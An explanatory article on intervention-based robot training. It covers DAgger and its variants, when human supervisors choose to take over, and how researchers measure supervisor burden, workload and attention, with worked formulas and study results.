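# Supervisor Fatigue and the Allocation of Human Attention in Intervention-Based Training

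## What is intervention-based training, and what does it ask of the supervisor?

Intervention-based training teaches a machine, usually a robot, while it attempts a task. A person watches, takes control when the attempt starts to go wrong, corrects the problem and hands control back. The system adds a recording of the correction to its training data. Researchers use the method to make robots reliable at tasks they previously managed only some of the time. Companies use their own versions. According to Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023), Waymo, Zoox and Amazon all rely on human operators when a machine gets into difficulty, and the operators' actions can then be used as training data.

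The person is called the supervisor, and a period when the supervisor controls the robot is called an intervention, or takeover. Interventions tend to be short but the supervision around them is long, and much of the method's difficulty comes from this difference.

### Why copying a person is not enough

A policy is the rule that turns what a robot observes, such as camera images and joint angles, into its next action. For a task like folding a towel, this rule is too complex to write by hand, so a neural network learns it from data. In imitation learning, the data come from a person. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, a person performs the task, often by steering the robot remotely (teleoperation), and each moment is recorded as a pair of what the robot observed and what the person did. The network learns to predict the person's action from the robot's observation.

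A spam filter's verdict on one email has no effect on which email arrives next, but a robot's action affects what the robot sees next. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov et al., 2012) describes the problem this caused when teaching a small drone to fly through a forest. Human pilots avoid trees early, so their demonstrations consist mostly of straight flight with trees off to the side. The learned policy was a little worse than the pilots, and it eventually pointed the drone straight at a trunk, closer than any pilot had come. The data had no example of the hard turn it then needed.

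Suppose a policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, and the task lasts T steps. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε. But a mistake at step t can put the robot somewhere unfamiliar, where it may keep making mistakes for the remaining T − t steps. Researchers call this compounding error. Over the whole task, the expected number of mistakes in the worst case is on the order of T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, it rises from 0.1 to as many as 10.

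The worst case is worse for robots, because their actions, such as joint movements, are continuous quantities. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error of a simple policy can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look harmless. A common way to reduce this error is action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. It helps, but *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that the worst-case error still grows at least as fast as (k+1)^(H/k), for chunks of k actions in a task of H steps. For 20 steps, that factor is about a million with single actions and about 1,300 with chunks of five. Ordinary robots do not behave this badly. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior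 Cloning* (2025), a better learning procedure alone cannot remove the exponential growth, but richer policies can, and so can data that spread more widely around the expert's usual path. Interventions are one way to get such data.

Many current robots run a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained model that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. Two recent papers suggest that robots running large pretrained models still need human intervention. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that small errors still lead these models into situations outside their data, and that some precise sub-tasks barely improve even after many more demonstrations. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that VLAs often cannot find the right movement in an unfamiliar corner case by themselves, and calls human intervention "an absolute necessity".

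### DAgger, and the trouble with labels

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, a classic imitation learning algorithm. An expert demonstrates the task, and the first policy learns from the demonstrations. Then the policy runs, and the expert gives the correct action for every situation it reaches. The program adds these labels to the old data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the process. The policy therefore learns from the situations it reaches, including ones that no competent person would enter.

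In return, the worst-case total error falls from T²ε to roughly uTε. Here ε is the error on the collected situations, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert acts correctly from then on. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the total grows in proportion to the length of the task. If the expert cannot recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

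The experiments supported this. In a kart-racing game on a track floating in space, more laps of demonstration alone did not reduce the number of falls because the laps were all similar. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 labels each, or about 50 minutes of driving at five labels a second. After the first lap, the expert's joystick input was recorded as labels but did not steer the kart. In a second experiment, on a Mario game, the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, so boredom could not affect its labels.

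People can label a policy's actions, but they do it badly. In the drone project, the pilot had to supply the correct command while the policy flew. Pilots turned too hard because they couldn't feel the drone respond, and they reacted late because they hadn't chosen the manoeuvres. Ross and colleagues drew a line on the video to show where the pilot's command would lead, and replayed the flights at a third of their speed for labelling. They also let the pilot take control to prevent a crash, which is effectively an intervention. The method worked, and the drone eventually avoided more than 680 trees, but labelling at that speed takes three times as long as flying.

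Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, tested how labelling a robot's attempts afterwards affects the policy it learns. Ten students taught an arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each supplied 60 demonstrations by remote control, and also a second set in which the last 40 were recordings of the robot's own attempts, which the student labelled with a mouse on half-speed video. Policies trained on the first set succeeded about 60% of the time, against 40% for the second. Five of the students then tried to reproduce their own earlier steering through the labelling screen. Their labels matched it only loosely, with a correlation of 0.60 for the arm's rotation and 0.22 for its extension.

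Laskey and colleagues concluded that demonstrations may be the better choice for powerful models. Their study was a small pilot, and poor labels were not the only possible explanation for its result, since the robot's mistakes also required recoveries that were harder to learn. It seems more natural to keep learning from the robot's own mistakes but drop the blind labelling. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) did this for a self-driving car in *HG-DAgger*. They objected to an optional feature of DAgger that makes a weighted random choice at every step between the human's action and the policy's. A driver whose steering works only some of the time perceives a lag and starts to overcorrect. Their driver instead took over when it seemed necessary and kept sole control until handing it back.

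### One training loop, step by step

In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) tested several forms of intervention-based training on a simulated robot arm that must pick up a ring from a random position and thread it over a fixed cylinder. The training loop is easiest to see in the form where the supervisor chooses when to step in.

The supervisor first gives 30 demonstrations, 2,687 steps in all, of a robot arm placing a ring on a cylinder, and a first policy learns to copy them. The supervisor then watches as the policy controls the arm. Grasping the ring properly and lowering it onto the cylinder are the delicate steps. If the ring comes down crooked and wedges against the cylinder's side, the supervisor takes over through the keyboard, lifts the ring, straightens it, and hands control back. The supervisor's steps are added to the 30 demonstrations, and the policy retrains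 on the enlarged set before the next attempt.

Over 10,000 steps of this training, the supervisor intervened 124 times and controlled the arm for 1,705 steps, about 14 per intervention. The final policy, working without help, threaded the ring in 57 of 100 trials. A policy that learned from 45 plain demonstrations did so in 24. The two policies had nearly the same amount of human data (4,392 and 4,004 steps), so most of the gain probably comes from where in the task the data were collected. The result comes from one simulated task, which was easier to supervise than a real one because the simulation paused whenever it was waiting for the supervisor's next keypress, while real objects would keep moving.

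The loop has since become much faster. Gu and colleagues run it on a real two-armed robot with a large pretrained model and retrain while the robot works. Their system deploys an improved policy after every five successful attempts, and a whole session takes less than an hour. In a task where the robot inserted a screwdriver bit into a holder, the 41 attempts kept for training totaled 21.6 minutes, and the supervisor was in control for 3.69% of that time, or about 48 seconds.

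### Four jobs, four uses of attention

Only those 48 seconds enter the training data as human skill. The supervisor also watched for the other 21 minutes or so, judged when to step in, confirmed each success, and was available to reset the scene. It helps to separate this work into four jobs because they draw on attention in quite different ways.

The supervisor has to watch the policy steadily for long periods, even though most of the time there is no need to intervene. Interventions become rarer as the policy improves.

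The decision to intervene is quick, but the supervisor must predict that an attempt is about to fail while it still looks more or less all right, and people are often late. The training procedure in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) allows for this. When the operator judges that failure is coming, they can return the robot to any point in its last five seconds, so that the correction starts before the error has grown. Taking over is then a small task in itself, even when the handover is well designed. The operator lines up their own pose with the robot's on a display, and control of the robot's hand passes to them gradually over two seconds.

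Correcting a robot takes skill and short bursts of complete concentration. In an example from Zhai and colleagues, a good operator putting a test tube into a rack deliberately slows down for the insertion and lifts the robot's hand to gain clearance. Learning such habits often takes weeks or months. Newcomers find remote control hard. In *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 14 participants steering a real robot unaided succeeded 34.5% of the time. Blending their commands with those of a VLA raised their success rate to as much as 77.4% and cut their workload by 28.2% on a standard questionnaire. The VLA alone succeeded 8.3% of the time.

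Resetting means putting a stuck robot or a scattered scene back into working order. The work is more physical than mental, but a person untangling a chain from a gripper is not watching anything else. Researchers call it a hard reset when it needs physical help, as it usually does outside simulation.

The system built by Zhai and colleagues divides the supervisor's different tasks between two people. The Floor Operator walks among the robots, watches them, decides when a takeover is needed and performs resets, while the Teleoperator sits still and only makes corrections. Zhai and colleagues argue that this reduces the burden of switching between tasks and shortens training. Their controlled comparisons test another component, a model that trims the robots' recordings, so the case for the split rests mainly on their experience with it.

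### Who decides when to step in

In a human-gated scheme, the supervisor decides when an intervention starts and ends, and so must keep watching the robot. In a robot-gated scheme, the robot's software decides when to request an intervention, and the supervisor can do other things until then.

A robot-gated scheme needs some measure of trouble, and value functions and ensembles are two common choices. A value function estimates how likely the robot is to finish the task, given the present situation and the planned action. The software learns it from recorded attempts. A situation with the ring on the cylinder counts as 1, and the estimate for any earlier situation should match, with a slight discount, the estimate for the situation that came after it. An ensemble is a set of models trained on different samples of the same data. Hoque and colleagues used five. Their proposed actions are similar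 where the data cover a situation well and vary more where the data are thin, so wide variation is a warning that the robot is on unfamiliar ground. The two measures can disagree. If a ring is wedged against the cylinder, the ensemble's proposals may be similar because the situation is common in the data, while the value function gives a low chance of success.

Researchers are actively developing robot-gated systems. *AutoIntervene* (2026) describes one that scores the camera images and the policy's planned actions, passes control to the operator when the scores are poor, and takes it back once the policy's proposals look sound again. But in reinforcement learning, where a robot improves by trial and reward, methods that use human takeovers generally still rely on the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and make the correction. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes this and proposes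 software to do all three.

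## When and how do people step in if the choice is theirs?

The standard recipe for leaving the choice to the supervisor is HG-DAgger, the method that Kelly and colleagues tried on a self-driving car. They treat the supervisor as a gate with two settings: g is 1 while the person has control and 0 while the policy has it. At each step the car carries out

g × (the person's action) + (1 − g) × (the policy's action).

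The gate goes to 1 when the car leaves the "permitted set", which is every situation the driver regards as safe. This set exists only in the driver's judgement. The driver could see the whole scene, while the policy received seven numbers, such as the car's speed and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane.

### What the gate records

Training began with 10,000 steps of human driving, in which the driver wove between stationary cars on a two-lane road. A first policy learned from these steps and then drove the car. The driver took over by turning the steering wheel and returned control by pressing a button. The program recorded data only while the driver had control, and retrained the policy after about 2,000 new steps, for five rounds in all. The last round produced fewer steps because the driver rarely needed to take over by then.

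In tests on a real car with simulated obstacles, the final policy had no collisions and never left the road. A policy trained on plain demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times, and one trained with DAgger had one collision and left the road once. Kelly and colleagues warn that these drives were too few to settle much, but their larger simulated tests pointed the same way.

At every takeover, the program also logged the policy's "doubt", the spread among the actions that an ensemble of networks proposed. The average of the last quarter of this log became a threshold. In simulation, the finished policy collided 12 times as often and left the road 20 times as often when it started from situations above the threshold as when it started from those below it. The threshold was also close to the best possible one for telling free road from obstacles. So the drivers' timing contained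 information about where the policy was weak, which is why later researchers have tried to train software to copy that timing.

### Correcting a large pretrained model

Researchers now use the same loop to adapt VLAs. *DeMaVLA* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot from the appliance maker Midea that folds laundry. Its model learned general skills from about 5,000 hours of demonstrations, and then people taught it to fold. An operator watches the robot take a garment from a basket, spread it out and fold it. If the robot's behaviour becomes unsafe, unstable or clearly poor, the operator takes over and returns the cloth to a workable state.

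The 37 hours of folding data consisted of 21.9 for shirts, 8.4 for skirts, 3.7 for pants and 3.0 for towels. The team collected corrections in that order and attributes the decreasing amounts to skills that carried over from one garment to the next. That is plausible for towels, which the robot folded in all 20 trials, but less so for pants, which it folded in 15 of 20. Across the four garments it succeeded 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.3% for π0, an openly released VLA that the team fine-tuned on the same tasks. The two systems also differed in architecture and pretraining, so the comparison does not show how much the corrections contributed.

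HG-DAgger and DeMaVLA both discard the steps in which the policy was in control and the person saw no reason to object. Other teams keep some of them. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) also train on attempts that the robot finished without help. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) train on nearly everything, including failures, and label each action. They use a value function to estimate whether the robot's own actions helped or hurt, but automatically label every human correction "positive". Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but they doubt that experts do. They call taking over "a disruptive event" and note that even experts vary in quality and cannot teach finer points such as speed.

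Hu and colleagues found a more specific weakness. Left to themselves, people push the task forward from whatever awkward position the robot is in, and they rarely back up. The team therefore gave its operators two rules. Operators had to return the robot to a familiar position before completing the current sub-task. They then had to end the attempt, because anything that followed would start from a position the policy had not reached alone. Backing up makes no progress on the task, but it is easier to learn than a difficult rescue and gives the robot another try. With five hours of data, the robot put a shirt on a hanger and hung it up in 78.3% of trials. An earlier project with a similar task had needed about 89 hours to reach 75%. The rules also beat HG-DAgger in the team's own tests, which suggests that it helps to tell supervisors how to intervene as well as when.

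### What prompts a takeover

The most detailed evidence on unprompted behaviour comes from *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026). Eight people who already knew how to steer robots each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned by trial and reward. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, about 40,000 of them under human control. Participants watched two camera views and could take over with a 3D mouse whenever the robot seemed to be failing or making no progress.

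To judge these decisions, the researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task, together with a value function, V, which is higher when fewer steps remain to the goal. They found little sign that people step in when the robot makes a bad move, as many simulated supervisors do. Measured against the best available action, the robot's action at the moment of takeover was about as good as its actions at other times. But before a takeover, V had levelled off or fallen over several steps.

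This led them to a simple model of the human gate. With s(t) for the situation at step t, the chance that a person steps in is

α if V(s(t)) − V(s(t − k)) < δ, and β otherwise.

Here k is how far back the supervisor looks and δ is the least progress the supervisor will tolerate. The best-fitting single setting for all people and tasks was k = 9 steps and δ = −0.158. Because δ is negative, the robot must lose progress to trigger the model, so "stalling" is a slightly loose name for the condition. In the simulations, α was about 0.60 and β about 0.38, so lost progress does not explain many of the takeovers.

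The model predicts individual takeovers weakly, but better than the alternatives. On held-out data, it predicted 61% of the moments when people intervened, though only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted actually happened. A model that reacts to single bad actions predicted 45% of the moments, and 11% of its predicted interventions happened. Random guessing at the rate people intervened scored 8% on both measures.

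The progress model worked much better for its intended purpose, standing in for people when researchers compare training methods. Four participants supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, 48 runs in all, and the researchers ranked the methods by final success. Simulated supervisors that followed the progress model produced the same ranking, a rank correlation of 1.0. Simulations using the single-bad-action model overrated HG-DAgger, and those using random takeovers overrated a different method. The match is unlikely to be luck, since six methods can be ordered in 720 ways. But rankings can match even when success rates differ, and both tasks were simple ones in which an arm lifts or moves an object.

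### How good the corrections are

Teegavarapu and colleagues also scored the corrections. They used the value function, which reflects the number of steps to the goal, to estimate how many steps would remain after a given action, n(a), and after the best action, n(a*). The score is n(a) / n(a*), so 1 is perfect. People's demonstrations averaged 1.91 and their corrections 3.16. One small movement can hardly triple the distance to the goal, so errors in the value function probably inflate both figures, and the gap between them is more informative than either. In a separate measure of whole interventions, the robot advanced more slowly than the reference policy would have in 83% of them and ended up further from the goal in 30%. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

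Where people had intervened, the trained policy also usually chose a different action from theirs, and one with a higher estimated value. Since the people and the policy both succeeded about 70 to 80% of the time, Teegavarapu and colleagues think they had often settled on different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A supervisor sees only what the robot is doing at that moment and cannot know which approach it is converging on. Strictly imitating the correction may then pull the policy toward two different methods.

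Their training method, also called Q-OIL, therefore uses corrections as hints. The policy gets a small extra reward for steps under human control, which steers its exploration towards them. This effect fades as interventions become rarer. The software estimates progress on the real task separately, because otherwise the extra reward would spread back to the mistakes that caused the takeover, and the robot would learn to favour them. When a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, it succeeded in 50% of trials after this training and in none after a method that combined ordinary reinforcement learning with imitation of the corrections. The supervisor took over 17 times with Q-OIL and 36 times with the other method. HG-DAgger performed well in simulations with flawless corrections, so its poor results elsewhere are probably due to flaws in the corrections people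 give.

Humanoid robots make taking over harder. *ROVE* (2026) describes training on a humanoid with dexterous hands, whose body and hand positions take 50 numbers to describe. When a supervisor sees a failure coming, the policy pauses while an operator in a headset and motion-capture gear tries to match the robot's posture. The supervisor then switches control to the operator. Even skilled operators start badly, by pulling a hand back, hesitating, or continuing clumsily from the position that was about to fail. *ROVE* calls this the adaptation stage and separates it from the recovery that follows.

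In the experiments, HG-DAgger, which ignores the difference and treats every human step as a good example, produced a hesitant policy that did worse than one trained on demonstrations alone, both at wiping a whiteboard and at putting bread into a toaster. *ROVE* instead places a large penalty at the end of the adaptation stage, so the value function scores the steps leading up to it low and the recovery high. Over three rounds, its success rate rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% with the toaster. The position of the penalty seems to matter. In an otherwise identical whiteboard set-up, moving it to the start of the takeover cut success from 65% to 50%, although with 20 trials per test that is a difference of three trials.

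### What experience changes

Operators also differ from one another. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnel systems. The robot learned nothing from the help, so this was not training, but the study isolates the decision to step in. Each person saw the same recording of the robot up to the moment they intervened, and could intervene once per tunnel system by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to measure how much ground the robot covered.

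The 11 novices stepped in earliest, mostly at obvious signs such as a robot that had stopped near a wall. The 11 intermediate and five experienced participants waited until the robot was closer to actually failing, because they knew it sometimes frees itself. One gave it 10 to 20 seconds to do so. Experienced operators also pointed the robot away from the trouble, while others sometimes sent it back into a narrow tunnel. On average, the robot did no better with novices' help than with none, but it did better with help from the other two groups. Novices still rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the experienced group and 4.2 for the intermediates, though only 19 people gave ratings.

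There were only five experts, and the statistical tests treat each person's four runs as independent, so the reported significance levels overstate how certain the differences are. The differences still fit the Q-OIL result. If people respond to a lack of progress, how long they tolerate it will depend on what they expect the robot to do next, and predicting that takes experience. In training, taking over too early uses human effort on a problem the policy might have solved, while taking over too late makes the rescue harder.

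When people step in depends on their attention as well as their experience. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models a supervisor who intervenes when the policy's error exceeds a threshold. A focused expert has a low threshold and reacts promptly, while a distracted one has a high threshold and responds only to critical errors, or never.

These differences complicate a suggestion in *I3L* (Su et al., 2026) that a falling intervention rate is a practical sign that a robot needs less additional data. Three operators with different amounts of experience each trained a robot arm to hang up mugs, over three rounds of 25 attempts. The share of the work done under human control, counted from the start of training, fell for all of them: from 16.1% to 11.8%, from 34.6% to 19.9%, and from 16.4% to 14.7%. The trend is encouraging, but one operator began at about twice the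 rate of the others, so it is safer to compare a supervisor's rate with their own earlier rate than with someone else's.

### Foresight and its price

The main advantage of human gating is that people can anticipate problems. They can tell that a shirt is about to slide off the table even if they have never seen this policy drop one. But they can miss mistakes when the robot isn't stuck and nothing looks wrong. In one of the tunnels, the robot turned down a long passage it had already explored instead of a short new one, and only a few participants noticed.

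When people decide for themselves when to step in, someone must watch the robot all the time. Kelly and colleagues say their method does not suit settings where the expert cannot quickly recognise danger and react, and much the same is true of a supervisor whose attention has lapsed. The need to watch remains as the robot improves. The first *I3L* operator watched for about five minutes per minute of correcting in the first round, and for seven and a half minutes per minute of correcting over the whole of training. Supervisors also do not seem attached to this arrangement. When Jiang and colleagues asked how help should begin, most participants, especially novices, preferred that the robot request it.

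## How is a supervisor's effort measured?

Whether a robot that asks for help takes less work to supervise than one that needs constant watching depends on what is counted. In one run of ThriftyDAgger, a method in which the robot requests help, Hoque and colleagues set a budget that allowed requests on about 1% of steps. The run stayed within the budget, with 84 interventions in 10,000 steps (0.84%). But the interventions were long, and the supervisor controlled the robot for 4,153 steps, or 42% of the run. Either 0.84% or 42% could be reported as the "intervention rate".

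Researchers use at least eight measures of supervisor effort, and each has a gap.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | How often the person takes over | How long each takeover lasts; watching |
| Human actions | Steps or commands while the person has control | Time spent working out what to do; watching |
| Intervention rate | Takeovers per attempt, or the share of steps under human control | The total work, which can be large at a low rate |
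| Watching time | Minutes spent observing the robot | How closely the person was looking |
| Idle robot time | Steps that robots spend waiting for a person | What the person was doing meanwhile |
| Second-task score | Other work the person gets done | How hard the person worked to get it done |
| NASA-TLX questionnaire | The person's own rating of the workload | Changes during the task; fatigue |
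| Eye and body signals | Pupil size, blinks, heartbeat, sweating | The reason a signal changed |

### The burden formula

*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) combines takeovers and corrective actions into a single measure called supervisor burden. Suppose a person makes 20 corrective actions in a session, and each change of control between person and robot takes as long as L actions. If she takes over ten times for two actions each, control changes 20 times, counting both directions, and her burden is 20L + 20. If she takes over twice for ten actions each, control changes four times and her burden is 4L + 20. If L is 10 because she has to walk across a room to reach the robot, the burdens are 220 and 60.

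The ThriftyDAgger version of the formula is slightly tidier:

B = C × (L + I)

Here C is the number of interventions, I is the number of human actions per intervention, and L is the handover delay in both directions, which makes it twice the L in *LazyDAgger*. The delay includes the time the person needs to stop what they were doing, take the controls and work out the robot's state.

The ring-and-cylinder task shows how much depends on L. SafeDAgger, an older robot-gated method, requests help when a classifier predicts that the policy's next action would differ too much from the supervisor's. Its requests are frequent and its interventions short. ThriftyDAgger requests help less often but keeps the person in control for longer. During training, an average successful attempt with SafeDAgger included 3.89 interventions and 19.8 human actions, while one with ThriftyDAgger included 0.88 interventions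 and 43.6 human actions. The action counts are totals for the whole attempt, so they already equal C × I, and the burdens are:

- SafeDAgger: 3.89L + 19.8
- ThriftyDAgger: 0.88L + 43.6

The two methods burden the supervisor equally when 3.01L = 23.8, which gives an L of about 8 steps. ThriftyDAgger burdens the supervisor less only if a handover adds more than that.

LazyDAgger is harder for ThriftyDAgger to improve on. It uses the same trigger as SafeDAgger but returns control only when the policy's proposed actions closely match the person's, so its interventions are fewer and longer. It averaged 1.46 interventions and 13.2 human actions, and ThriftyDAgger demands less of the supervisor only if a handover takes more effort than about 52 steps of control.

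Hoque and colleagues also timed ten people on a faster version of the task and found that they took about two seconds per action. At that rate, 8 steps take roughly 16 seconds and 52 steps take about 105 seconds. Someone who has to look up from other work could easily take 16 seconds to respond. A delay of 105 seconds would fit a supervisor in another part of the building.

The averages also leave out failed attempts. Hoque and colleagues had a good reason for this, since failed attempts tend to run until the time limit, which inflates their action counts. But supervisors work during failed attempts too. Over the whole run, ThriftyDAgger needed 84 interventions and 4,153 human actions, and LazyDAgger needed 82 and 996, so ThriftyDAgger took more total effort however many steps a handover is counted as. But it also finished the task 76 times during training, against 37 for LazyDAgger. Dividing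 all the effort by the number of successes gives 1.11 interventions and 54.6 actions for ThriftyDAgger, and 2.22 and 26.9 for LazyDAgger. By that measure, ThriftyDAgger takes less effort if a handover counts as more than about 25 steps. The same experiment therefore gives a threshold of 52 steps for successful attempts only, 25 steps for all effort per success, and none for total effort. None of these figures account for the better policy ThriftyDAgger produced, which succeeded in 73 of 100 unaided trials, against 48 for LazyDAgger's.

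Thresholds are difficult to compare across experiments because the unit, one action, changes from task to task. Hoque and colleagues calculated a "cutoff latency" above which LazyDAgger burdens the supervisor less than SafeDAgger. Counting handovers in one direction only, it was 0, 4.3 and 7.6 actions for three simulated walking and running robots. For a real two-armed robot that smoothed and folded cloth, it was 0.28. On the cloth task, LazyDAgger reduced handovers from 53 to 21 but required nine more human actions. Each of those actions was a complete pick-and-drag of the fabric, which the person chose by clicking on an image, and it probably took much longer than one keypress on the ring task. The supervisor of the walking robots was another program, so there was no human handover to time.

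### Adding the time spent watching

The formula has no term for watching, and this flatters human-gated methods. HG-DAgger averaged 1.49 interventions and 20.3 human actions per successful attempt, so its burden looks modest. But the robot was in control for another 97.1 steps, and the supervisor had to watch all of them, which makes about 117 steps of attention per attempt. A simple extension is

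B = C × (L + I) + w × W

where W is the number of steps spent watching and w is the cost of watching for one step, compared with steering for one step. If watching rules out all other work, w is 1. If a robot-gated method frees its supervisor completely between requests, W is 0. With those values, the four methods compare as follows.

| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Burden if L = 4 | Burden if L = 20 | Burden if L = 20, with watching |
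|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 19 | 42 | 42 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 26 | 50 | 147 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 35 | 98 | 98 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 47 | 61 | 61 |

HG-DAgger goes from second lightest to heaviest, and w does not have to be 1 for this to happen. With L at 20, it becomes heavier than ThriftyDAgger if a step of watching takes an eighth as much effort as a step of steering, and heavier than SafeDAgger if watching takes half as much.

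On the other hand, giving every method the same L is a little unfair, because a supervisor who is already watching knows what the robot is doing and can take over quickly. If that handover takes no time, HG-DAgger's burden is 117 steps, and SafeDAgger's is higher once each of its handovers takes more than 25 steps, or about 50 seconds. A robot that interrupts its supervisor often enough can therefore be a greater burden than one that needs watching all the time. W may not be 0 for robot-gated methods either, since a supervisor who doesn't trust the robot to ask for help will keep glancing at it.

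### Return on human effort

With many robots, the natural question is how much the fleet achieves for the help it receives. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, proposed a measure for this called return on human effort:

(M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

M is the number of people, N is the number of robots, and the total reward is a score for all the robots' work. Human time is the number of steps that people spend controlling or resetting robots, and a hard reset counts for every step it takes. The formula is the average reward per robot divided by the average helping time per person, apart from the 1, which prevents division by zero. Both totals cover the fleet's whole period of operation, so when early help improves the policy, later gains can make up for the time spent helping.

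Suppose ten people look after 100 robots. The robots earn a reward of 5,000, perhaps one point per parcel sorted, and the people spend 499 steps helping. The return is 0.1 × 5,000 / 500 = 1. If the people help for 999 steps and the robots earn 6,000, the return falls to 0.1 × 6,000 / 1,000 = 0.6, although the robots have sorted more parcels. Which result is better depends on how much a parcel is worth compared with an hour of someone's time, which the ratio does not include.

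The measure behaves oddly at the extremes. If nobody helps and the robots earn only 200 before they get stuck, the return is 0.1 × 200 / 1 = 20. Adding ten more people who never touch a robot doubles the return, because M doubles and nothing else changes. These problems matter less when the measure is used as intended, to compare ways of assigning the same people to the same robots, but it would be a poor guide to how many people to hire.

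Return on human effort does not account for monitoring or fatigue. Time that an on-call supervisor spends watching screens adds nothing to the total human time, and a step of help counts the same in the eighth hour as in the first. The metric also has no separate term for handovers, although the Fleet-DAgger methods set a minimum length for each takeover to prevent rapid switching.

Robots wait longer when their supervisors are overloaded, so idle robot time is a partial measure of supervisors' workload. But idle time is not always a sign of bad supervision. One method in *Fleet-DAgger* deliberately leaves stuck robots idle early in training so that people can teach the policy instead of resetting robots that would soon fail again.

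### What is left over for a second task

Another way to measure a supervisor's effort is to add a second task, such as responding to occasional sounds. If the supervisor responds more slowly, the main task is presumably taking more of their capacity. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) explains that a person can keep their errors low by working much harder, so a good score on the main task may hide a heavy workload. According to Fogelberg, Cao and Thorvald (2025), in *Cognitive ergonomics*, scores on the main task reveal workload only when it is very high. Second-task scores are more sensitive, but a second task that suits a real workplace is hard to find.

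Hoque and colleagues had people play a card-matching game as a second task while supervising three simulated robots. Participants found an average of 33.0 pairs with ThriftyDAgger and 17.7 with SafeDAgger. The number of pairs is closer to what an employer cares about than the number of handovers, because it includes the effect of losing one's place in the game. HG-DAgger had no score because participants were told to watch the robots continuously. A score of zero would fit those instructions, but nobody tested how much other work a person could do while watching.

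The answer would also depend on the second task. A driver can follow spoken directions more easily than written ones because reading competes with watching the road. Similarly, a supervisor watching video might manage to listen to a meeting but not to play a card game. A second-task score measures how well someone can do two particular tasks at once, so it is risky to treat it as a general measure of spare attention.

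### Asking the supervisor

The usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which researchers at the American space agency developed in the 1980s to assess pilots' workload. After a task, people rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Each rating runs from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. In the original scoring, people also compare all 15 pairs of scales and choose the more relevant one in each. The number of times they choose a scale is its weight, from 0 to 5, and the overall score is the weighted average of the six ratings. The simpler "raw" version is the plain average.

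The two versions can give quite different results for a supervisor, whose work is mostly mental. Imagine someone who has watched a robot for an hour and gives these ratings:

| Scale | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 |
| Frustration | 60 | 4 |
| Effort | 50 | 3 |
| Performance | 20 | 2 |
| Time pressure | 30 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |

The raw NASA-TLX score is 240 / 6 = 40 and the weighted score is 810 / 15 = 54. Despite this difference, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, recommend the raw version because earlier analysis found that the weights do not improve the measurement.

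Their review gives reasons for caution about the questionnaire as a whole. The average score across 556 papers was 42, but even people who only had to wait scored 12 and 14.8 in two samples, so the scale does not start at zero in practice. Equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in workload, so a score of 80 may not mean a third more workload than a score of 60. The performance scale puts "good" at the low end, the opposite of what people expect, and Taylor (2026) found in *Tipping the Scales* that this reversal leads to confusion and wrong answers.

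Babaei and colleagues also tested the questionnaire on 98 people who typed sentences with a single key. Each person rated the task with both the raw NASA-TLX and a newer questionnaire about 17 mental and physical resources, such as short-term memory and hearing. If both measured workload, their scores should have agreed closely, but the correlation was only 0.23. This could mean that one of the questionnaires is poor, or that "workload" covers several things. Either is a concern because the field usually reports a single score.

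Researchers often shorten the questionnaire, which makes the results harder to interpret. In the three-robot test, for instance, participants rated only mental demand and frustration, on a scale from 1 to 5. Babaei and colleagues advise against unvalidated versions like this one. The ratings can still show that people disliked one method more than another, but they aren't comparable with NASA-TLX scores from other studies.

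### Do the measures agree?

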